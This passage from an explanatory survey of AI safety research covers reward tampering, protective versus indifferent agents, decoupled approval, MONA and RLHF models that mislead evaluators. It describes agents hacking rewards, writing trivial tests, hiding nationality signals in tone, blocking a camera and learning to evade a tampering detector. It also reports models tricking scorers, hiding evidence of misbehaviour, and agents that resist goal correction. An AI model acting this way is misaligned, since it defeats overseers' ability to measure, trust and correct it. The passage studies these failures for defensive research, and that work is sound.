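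Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. It changes one subscript in the agent's objective. At step *k*, the two agents maximise these sums over future steps *t*:

standard learner: Σ R(*sₜ*; *θₜ*)

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(*sₜ*; *θₖ*)

Here *sₜ* is the state of the grid at step *t*. The standard learner scores each future state with the reward function that will apply at that time, so it gains by changing that function. The current-reward-function agent scores every future state with the function that applies now. This is Dewey's idea, and it removes the agent's reason to step on the tiles.

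It doesn't settle how the agent treats a change someone else makes to its function. An agent that values rocks today and diamonds tomorrow may spend half its time pushing rocks into the goal area and the other half removing them. A protective agent takes the coming change into account when it plans, while an indifferent agent plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions.

Suppose the agent can go straight past the user and have something in the goal area for 10 steps, or take a detour and have it there for 8. The agent currently values a rock at 1 and a diamond at −1, and forecasts these totals:

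| Route | Protective agent's forecast | Indifferent agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | −10, because it will switch to diamonds | 10, because it assumes it will still push a rock |
| Around the user | 8 | 8 |

The protective agent takes the detour and gathers rocks. The indifferent agent walks past the user, who corrects its reward function. The agent then gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

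The indifferent agent gets the right result from a false forecast. It has no more reason to seek correction than to avoid it, so it learns the right goal only because the user is in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would push rocks for the whole game.

Both designs assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores states of the world, not its own future contents. The protective agent's design also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

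Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, a common training algorithm that estimates an action's value from what the agent will actually do next, may produce protective agents. Q-learning, another common algorithm, assumes the best available action will follow and may produce indifferent agents.

### Accidents and corrections

Protecting a goal is useful when the goal is right. Unlike an indifferent agent, a protective agent would guard its reward function against a software fault or an intruder. But it judges every change by how well its later self would serve its present goal, so a correction from its designer can look as bad as an attack. It will therefore also protect a wrong goal from the people who want to fix it.

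Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to designers, who must decide whether they worry more about accidents or uncorrected mistakes. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of starting with a wrong goal that its designers would later correct, and a 1% chance of losing a right goal by accident. If both failures are equally bad, designers should prefer indifference. After years of good behaviour, the chance that the system has such a wrong goal might fall below the chance that it loses a right one by accident.

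Even then, an accidental change to an indifferent agent's reward function is easier to repair than a wrong goal that a capable agent protects. Designers can keep a copy of the reward function, restrict who may edit it, and restore it after an accident, and the indifferent agent won't resist. They have no comparable remedy for the capable agent. This favours indifference for any system whose goal is still in doubt, which probably includes every system that has to learn its goal from people.

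The analysis also narrows the older argument that advanced systems will preserve their goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that Steve Omohundro's 2008 version depends on the agent considering how a change of goal would affect its later actions. Goal preservation therefore follows from a particular way of planning, and designers could choose a different one.

An indifferent agent, however, can't prepare for a new goal, because it plans as though the old one will last. If the designers announce on Monday that the agent will switch from rocks to diamonds on Tuesday, it will still spend Monday filling the goal area with rocks, and it might smash the diamonds if they are in the way.

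### Agents that learn without steering the lesson

A learning agent can prepare for a correction without resisting it, provided it can't influence which goal it will learn. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance to diamonds being the right goal and a 30% chance to rocks. It can ask the user and become certain, but until it asks, it expects a 70% chance that the answer will be diamonds. If it could instead ask a passer-by who always says rocks, and would believe him, it would have a reason to do so whenever rocks were easier to collect. Everitt and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it rules this out, because the agent's actions can't change what it expects, on average, to learn about its goal.

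One way to build such a process is direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about fixed preferences, as in the off-switch game. It therefore gains nothing by distorting that evidence. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows she is trustworthy, and it doesn't learn from sources it distrusts.

This requires assumptions like those for the protective agent. The user's feedback must affect the world only through what the agent does with it, carry information only about her preferences, and have no effect on the true reward. The designer also has to write the rule that connects feedback to preferences. The agent can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes the true reward and so can't check its conclusions.

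A mistake in the rule can make the agent ignore a correction. Suppose it begins with 90% confidence in rocks, and the user tells it to collect diamonds. If it believes she is right 95% of the time, its confidence in diamonds becomes:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

If the agent believes she is right only 60% of the time, the result is about 14%, and it keeps collecting rocks. Rules that assume a roughly rational user also don't describe what she would say after the agent tampered with her.

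Counterfactual rewards make such a rule unnecessary. The agent estimates what reward function people would have installed if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function. In the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that she would have rewarded diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating her, because its goal depends on what she would have done if it hadn't.

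For this to work, the harmless policy must barely influence the person choosing the rewards, and she must choose them by the same process in the real and imagined cases. The agent must also be able to learn that process. Even then, it may ignore a good correction. Suppose an engineer only thinks of limiting memory use after the agent's cache crashes her server. If the agent had done nothing, the server wouldn't have crashed and she would never have added the limit, so the agent could conclude that the limit isn't part of its goal. This seems a serious weakness, since people often discover what they want when something goes wrong.

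Neither method limits how the agent gets its information. The agent can't choose the answer, but it may have an incentive to get it sooner. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that interrogates its user by force. They suggest making a learning agent indifferent to changes in its learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function.

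### Fooling a function that stays intact

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function's inputs as a separate problem. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The function still rewards arrival, but it receives false information. Similarly, an observation-utility agent whose function scored only the timer's reading would accept a false reading from a broken timer. Dewey's design prevents this only if the function scores what actually happened.

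In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only a few nearby tiles, and its reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard learner has a reason to cover its view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. To predict what it will see once the lens is clear again, the agent must track where the real diamonds are. A reward function with access to these beliefs could give points only for real diamonds.

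But someone has to make sure the function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent might represent 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function that still used the old code would reward the opposite of what its designers wanted. A protective agent may therefore try to preserve the way it represents the world, just as it preserves its goal. Everitt and colleagues argue that an indifferent agent keeps its representations stable enough for people to interpret in principle, though it may not be possible in practice for a large neural network.

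Their analysis shows which objectives give an agent no reason to tamper, but it does not show that an agent trained on such an objective will adopt it. It also assumes that someone has found a reward function worth protecting.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) analyses which behaviour the training algorithm would strengthen when the agent can corrupt its own feedback. The analysis does not assume that the agent has a utility function.

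Suppose an agent had to describe each action to an engineer and receive her score before acting. Even if it then tampered with her ratings, she would already have scored that action. But waiting for her score before every step would be far too slow.

Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses that rating to adjust only the probability of the rated action. If the action it carries out tampers with the rating, the inflated rating usually goes to a different action.

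Suppose the agent can cache data, change nothing or rig the rating form, and that rigging the form adds 10 points to whatever rating comes in at that step. At first it chooses each action a third of the time, so with separate questions every action's rating rises by 10/3 on average:

| Action | Engineer's true rating | Rating when the agent asks about what it did | Average rating when it asks separately |
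|---|---|---|---|
| Cache data | 6 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Change nothing | 2 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Rig the form | 1 | 11 | 4.3 |

When the agent asks about what it just did, rigging the form gets the highest rating. When it asks separately, all three ratings are too high by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. If the agent later rigs the form in only 5% of steps, every rating is half a point too high, and the order is still the same.

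The proof uses the fact that policy gradient methods respond to differences between ratings. These methods adjust the policy by multiplying each rating by a term that shows how to make the rated action more likely. With a true rating *δ*, a corruption *c* and a question about action *k*, the average adjustment is:

E[(*δ* + *c*) × ∇log π(*k*)] = E[*δ* × ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

The policy π gives each action its probability, and ∇log π(*k*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The agent draws its two actions independently, so the corruption can be averaged separately from ∇log π(*k*). The average of ∇log π(*k*) is always 0, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Corruption can therefore make individual updates noisier, but it has no effect on average.

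Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which needs an extra correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the algorithm can favour tampering even though the feedback is the same, so examining the feedback alone would not reveal the problem.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the rating of every action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. For instance, an agent might convince the engineer that rigging the form is a good idea, which would raise the rating of only that action.

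Suppose the agent chooses only between caching data and this kind of persuasion, and the persuasion adds 10 points only to its own true rating of 1. If the agent uses persuasion in a fraction *p* of steps, persuasion's average rating is 1 + 10*p*, which exceeds the rating of 6 for caching data only when *p* is above one half. The agent will therefore learn to avoid persuasion if it rarely tries it, but will learn to use it more if it already uses it most of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that their method would often still work if such actions are rare enough. A model that already flatters its users before this training could start above the threshold and learn to flatter them more.

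The engineer also has to rate each action by its long-term effects, because the agent looks only one step ahead. She has to imagine those effects, because the agent may never carry out the action.

### What happened when agents could move their own rewards

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where feedback takes the form of physical objects (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *REALab*). Typically, the distance between two blocks represents a number. The agent learns from that number, but it can also pick up the blocks and move them. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

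The blocks stand for any feedback that an agent can influence, including a person's opinions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It could encourage her to play addictive games, because someone who mainly wants to play is easy to predict and please.

In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode. The best strategy is therefore to gather the small apples before opening the door. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

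| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

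The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients tampered no more often than an agent with a secure reward. The remaining 6% may not reflect deliberate tampering by either agent, because an agent can also disturb the blocks by accident. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, so they recommend considering tampering and task performance together.

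Most of the improvement came from approval itself. With policy gradients, approval reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, and asking about a separate action reduced it by another 12 percentage points. Agents that learned from ordinary approval looked only one step ahead, as in MONA, so they had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. But they picked up the blocks when they came across them while collecting apples.

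How well this protection works elsewhere depends on how much a single action can do. In the apple task, an action is a small movement, but for an office assistant, one action might be "prepare the quarterly report", which could include changing how the company measures the assistant's work. Looking one step ahead offers little protection when a step is that large, so separate questions would matter more.

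Each result is an average over two training runs with different random starting conditions, or seeds. Returns varied by less than 1 point between seeds, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 could easily be chance. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points, which makes the fall from 18% to 6% more convincing. The tampering rate for standard learning varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, but it was so high that this hardly affects the comparison.

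The supervisor in these tests was a neural network that had been trained with secure access to the true rewards. Its ratings were therefore more accurate and consistent than a person's would be, and it could supply them throughout roughly 100 million steps. But it didn't try to penalise tampering, so the low tampering rates didn't depend on a supervisor that could recognise every form of tampering. The blocks also didn't fully satisfy the assumption that corruption is the same for every question, which suggests that the method can work even when that assumption doesn't fully hold.

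Uesato and colleagues built a tampering detector that failed badly. They trained a neural network on examples of tampering and ordinary behaviour, then tested it on a standard agent it hadn't seen, and it caught every episode of tampering. They then used it in training to lower the agent's reward when tampering seemed likely and to end the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%.

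The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. The detector had accurately identified tampering by earlier agents, but training rewarded the new agent for tampering in a way the detector missed. A developer who watched only the detector might conclude that the tampering was going away. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with a method that doesn't reward undetected tampering, or using the detector only to decide whether to deploy a finished system.

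Real feedback may be even harder to check. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and earns reward for profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so the system makes small changes to the program that values them. The firm could find out what its assets are worth by selling everything, but doing this regularly would be very expensive. Until then, it might value its assets at $1 million when they would sell for $10.

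Separating an agent from its feedback also helps prevent tampering. A robot in a closed room can't easily reach the computer that calculates its reward, and a model that learns only from old data can't influence that data. But an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, and developers often collect new data after each round of training. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation can contain more capable agents indefinitely, so they prefer designs that remove the agent's reason to tamper.

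### Evaluators and goals in language models

Language models already try to alter their evaluators in some settings, as Thaman's agent and Redwood Research's test-editing models did. Greenblatt and researchers from METR found that OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident worked for days to trick a scorer into accepting their cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

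The models in these cases seem to behave more like the standard learner on the grid than the protective agent. They pursue the score, but a model could do that without trying to stop someone from later changing its goals.

The experiment by Khursheed and colleagues is more relevant to goal preservation. A model that protected its constitution could have kept refusing harmful requests, leaving almost no harmful answers for the training to reward. The models complied instead, which is evidence that they did not strongly preserve their goals. But they may not have understood that their answers were changing them. The protective agent on the grid avoids the user only because it can predict what she will do to its goal.

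A more capable model might protect its goal by doing what the grader wants, so that training is less likely to change it. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested could have valued reward itself or sought it to protect another goal. To distinguish these explanations, a test has to vary whether the model believes its answers will affect its training. A model that seeks reward only to protect its goal should stop trying to please the grader once it believes training is over.

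GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour is just as hard to interpret. Hiding the evidence would protect whatever goal the model had, because people can't correct behaviour they don't know about. But a model that had only learned that cheating scores badly when it is discovered would also hide the evidence. Either way, the immediate damage is that the people overseeing the model lose the information they need to correct it.

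## Whether to judge steps or results

An overseer can decide what training rewards, even if she may never see the evidence of misbehaviour. If she rewards results, the system can find strategies she wouldn't have thought of, including ones she would have forbidden. If she rewards each step for looking sensible, the system learns only strategies she can recognise as useful and misses good ones that look like mistakes.

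Suppose the agent working on the slow script earns a reward only for the final running time. It might reorganise the program in a way no engineer would have suggested and make it ten times faster. It might also make the benchmark easier in one step and exploit that change in a later step. An engineer who rates every edit before seeing its effect would probably reject both the reorganisation and the change to the benchmark.

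### Steps and answers in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two approaches on maths problems, where a solution has visible steps and a known answer. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested them on primary-school problems. Feedback on final answers (outcome supervision) led to about as many correct answers as feedback on each step (process supervision) and took less labelling. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and reducing such cases required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. The researchers' best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

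*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used competition problems and found a clearer advantage for judging steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and reward models then picked the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers. These reward models only chose among finished solutions and were not used to train the model that wrote them, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a model is trained to score well with a judge of steps.

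Many reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 nevertheless learned mainly from verifiable results, which are easy to check and don't require a judge that the model could learn to fool. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model gave three reasons for abandoning reward models that score each step. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to determine. A trained judge of steps also invites reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining it.

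Some later step-level methods do not need human labels. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on whether those attempts reach the right answer. Training on these scores raised a small model's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. But because this method rates a step by its results, in a task with a loophole it would also reward a step that set up a successful hack. *MONA* excludes such step scores for this reason.

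### How MONA works

Scoring steps doesn't by itself stop an agent from preparing a hack. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so the agent learns to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this later credit. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025, building on Christiano's idea of an agent guided by approval. In a situation *s*, the two methods favour the action *a* that maximises:

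ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*(*s*, *a*) + expected sum of *γ*ᵏ × (reward *k* steps later)

MONA: *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

As in assistance games, *γ* is the discount factor. In the second formula, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the job is finished, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She makes this estimate without seeing the action's eventual results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by relying on her foresight.

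Suppose loosening the benchmark earns nothing now but lets a later edit earn 10 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits much of that gain to the step that loosened the benchmark. Under MONA, the later edit still earns its points, but the earlier step is scored only on its own reward and the engineer's opinion of it. This discourages the earlier step if she sees less reason for it than for a useful edit, even if she doesn't recognise it as the start of a hack.

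*MONA* also contains a short proof about incentives, based on a diagram of what each action can influence. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present reward, the overseer's approval and the immediate result of its action. A MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

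### Tests, loans and boxes

The developers built three environments in which ordinary training leads to multi-step reward hacking, meaning hacks that no single step can achieve. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and lasted two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward reinforced the first step.

In the first environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but had no instructions to check how much of the problem they covered. The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests the code passed. With some invented ratings, and leaving out small penalties, the rewards might look like this:

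| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares 0.09 with 0.08, so it favours thorough tests.

The real agents behaved much like this in ten runs per method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test and repeat it ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests the agents had written, but lower on separate tests that neither had seen. The developers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what the model explored.

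The example depends on the thorough tests earning slightly more at the first step. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the agent didn't write trivial tests when those are easiest to write. Lindner suspects that the rater slightly preferred thorough tests, as a person would, but the team never tried a rater that ignored thoroughness. MONA removed the advantage of trivial tests, so something else, such as the rater's taste or the model's existing habits, had to favour thorough ones.

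In the second environment, the agent first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The developers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

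Over five runs per method, MONA came close to that limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor rarely objected to either. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same facts more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the developers changed only the nationality on an application, its reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely moved. The ordinary agent probably hid the signal in its tone because the original model already avoided mentioning nationality. Pressure from the monitor doesn't explain it, since the agent still used tone in a run where the developers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

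They also gave the summaries to an ordinary Flash model to see whether the agent's two steps were working together. Early in training, the Flash model earned almost as much reward as the agent, so the agent had first learned to write summaries that would sway any reader. By the end, the Flash model earned only about half as much as the agent, because the agent had become better at reading its own hints. MONA is meant to stop the agent from leaving hints for itself, but in this case it also stopped the agent from writing summaries that would sway any reader.

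The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports exact rates from the data the developers released:

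| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The approval here came from a program that could already do the task properly, and most real tasks don't have such a good overseer. In another test, the developers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

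The researchers also used the grid to test settings between the two methods, in which the agent optimises over a few future steps and relies on approval beyond that. With a very short horizon and poor approval, the agent often failed to push in any box. A somewhat longer horizon made up for noisy approval, but with a long one the hack returned. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were still safe. A designer who knew how many steps the simplest hack would take could use this to choose a horizon, but in practice she has to guess.

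A fourth environment produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have gained by secretly taking turns to win at low prices. The ordinary agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding hints in their opening bids, but never settled on one. There was therefore no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The developers discouraged this with a small penalty for long programs. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear also hacks its reward in a single step. The developers argue that such hacks are easier to catch because the agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge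 accurately, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

The protection also weakens if approval depends on what happens later. In the loan task, the developers tried rating each summary by letting a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the other model. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why.

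Richard Ngo had raised a more basic objection in 2020. An overseer who estimates future prospects has to imagine a future, and she can be wrong about whether it's good. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI system that writes a book. Its overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without noticing that the book would be propaganda in favour of AI. Her approval then rewards the first step of a long plan to fool her, even though the AI was trained to look only one step ahead.

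Lindner accepts that the highest-scoring behaviour under MONA might be of this kind. He thinks training is unlikely to reach it, because each preparatory step would have to earn at least as much approval as an honest one, and most such steps look strange. Filan answers with an admittedly unrealistic story in which an AI system that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves its overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer foresees that she'll approve of it later, takes that as a good sign and approves now, so training favours slightly stronger versions. Lindner doesn't object to the story's logic, but points out that future reward is influencing the overseer's present approval.

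Filan thinks an overseer is safe if she doesn't foresee the high reward, or if she also foresees the bad way the agent would get it. The danger is that she foresees the reward but not how the agent would get it. For example, she might approve a plan to set up a company because she is confident it will achieve its aim, without being able to tell how. Lindner thinks people who imagine the consequences themselves will seldom be in this position, but he concedes that an approval signal has to avoid it and that he has no general method for ensuring this.

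Most real overseers would also need a trained model to give approval on their behalf. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one that predicted the intended behaviour and one that predicted the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in the rest. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that hardly ever succeeds at anything has little chance to cheat, so the run doesn't establish whether learned approval is safe. It does suggest that a weak overseer can substantially reduce the agent's performance on the intended task.

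### Actions and written reasoning

A step in MONA ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it is an action, such as submitting a set of tests. In the maths experiments, a step was a piece of written reasoning. The difference matters for models that reason in writing before acting. If a model makes notes about the slow script before editing it, the engineer can rate the edit without grading the notes.

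Penalising a model's written reasoning can make it less informative, because training may remove the words that drew the penalty without changing the behaviour they described. OpenAI's practice in 2026 is to hide this reasoning from its automated graders, so they score only the model's actions and answer. People can still read the reasoning as evidence of why the model acted as it did.

An explanation addressed to the overseer is different, because she uses it to decide how much to approve. *MONA* allows the agent to argue for an action before she rates it, which could help her recognise a good idea she would otherwise reject. It also warns that this makes single-step hacking more likely, because training would then reward persuasive explanations even if they were inaccurate.

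### How much ability approval costs

An agent can perform better when its overseer approves its steps than when it copies her. Suppose she accurately rates each action by how well she would do if she took over afterwards. *MONA* proves that an agent that always picks the highest-rated action will then do at least as well as she would alone. The agent could always choose the action she would take next, so it picks another only when she would do at least as well from there. For example, suppose her next edit would lead her to a script that runs in 60 seconds, but one of the agent's ideas would let her reach 50. The agent uses its own idea, and it can make a similar gain at every later step.

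The same example shows how judging individual steps can make an agent less capable. If an edit helps only when followed by another edit she would never make, it looks worthless to her. She can recognize the value of some of these edits by assuming that the agent will continue the work, but she still has to see why the edit might help.

The standard example of such a loss is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA's developers think their method would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure, because Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it and commentators seemed to grasp its purpose. A top player might therefore have rated it highly enough for the method to learn it. Filan considers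 some opening moves that programs discovered later to be harder cases. Players often had to look about ten moves ahead to understand those, but a typical game lasts around 200, so even modest look-ahead might have been enough.

Lindner expects the loss to be tolerable in research. He finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, and he often recognises a student's idea as excellent even though he wouldn't have had it himself. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a better researcher than he is, and one trained on the approval of better researchers might be better still. He doesn't claim that such an agent would do as well as one trained on results could if the reward were specified correctly.

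That condition probably separates the tasks where approval is worth the loss of ability from those where it isn't. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so restricting a system to steps that a mathematician finds promising would make it less able and add very little safety. When nobody can measure the result well, as with a research plan or a large software project, some of the ability lost by requiring approval is the ability to exploit the measure. The MONA agent in the programming task, for example, scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. The slow script falls between these cases, because running time is easy to measure but an agent with enough steps can alter the benchmark.

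MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually notice and correct. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. The case for accepting MONA's drawbacks has grown since then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick a scorer. This is much closer to the long, multi-step hacking that MONA targets, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

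Nobody can yet quantify how much ability capable systems would lose by learning from approval instead of results, because the experiments used small tasks that the developers had designed to be hackable. Filan suggested measuring this in Go. A program would learn from the approval of a strong amateur, or of an older program that plays at that level, and researchers would see how far it surpassed its overseer. Go has an exact score, so they could also measure the loss by comparing the program with one trained on wins and losses.

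## How an evaluator can assess work beyond its own ability

A strong amateur could train a Go program to play better than she does, as long as she recognises good moves that she wouldn't have found herself. Feedback guides a system toward what its designers want only where they can tell good work from bad, because otherwise training rewards the system for making bad work look good.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on people. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on tests of their own. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work:

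| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of human judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. For the model trained on general preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8.

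The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them, so they weren't careless. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused the problem.

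The models were small and the judges hurried, but later studies suggest the same conclusion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a listener's beliefs. In one test with stubborn listeners, 100 training steps raised the number of made-up claims from about one per game to more than six.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of puzzles with an AI assistant. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them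 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The researchers had picked puzzles that people found difficult, so these rates may not apply to experts. But someone who rates AI systems' work and never learns which ratings were mistaken is in much the same position as the participants who didn't see the answers.

People may not keep track of their own judgments. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain why. In 200 trials, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected response before asking for the explanation, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Models that act as judges have a related weakness. When Wu pressed them to abandon a preference, the median model did so about 91% of the time.

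### Waiting for the outcome

An evaluator who can't predict a result can sometimes wait and judge it once it happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping assistant that knew the features of several products, while its simulated customers had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she paid $800 when a suitable television cost $600, she scored 0.75.

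Some assistants learned from ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. One falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution a customer wanted. In the main experiment, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' true score fell below zero. Other assistants learned from ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulation of what they had bought, and both measures improved. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but the simulation of the purchase doesn't depend on what the assistant told her.

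A language model played both the customer and the evaluator in the main experiments, though a study with real users also favoured the later ratings. The method works only if someone can observe or simulate the important consequences. A television's resolution is easy to check, but the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem may take decades to appear.

### Recursive reward modelling

Other methods help the evaluator before the outcome is known. In recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on a narrow job that they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a second system with a harder job, and that system can help them judge a third. In an example from Leike and colleagues, people want to train a system to write fantasy novels but can't read and assess thousands of them. They train assistants to summarise plots, check grammar and describe how characters develop, and then use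 the assistants' reports to rate each novel.

The method assumes that at every level, helping to judge a task is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a logical formula:

there is a plan *x* such that, for every objection *y*, *x* survives *y*

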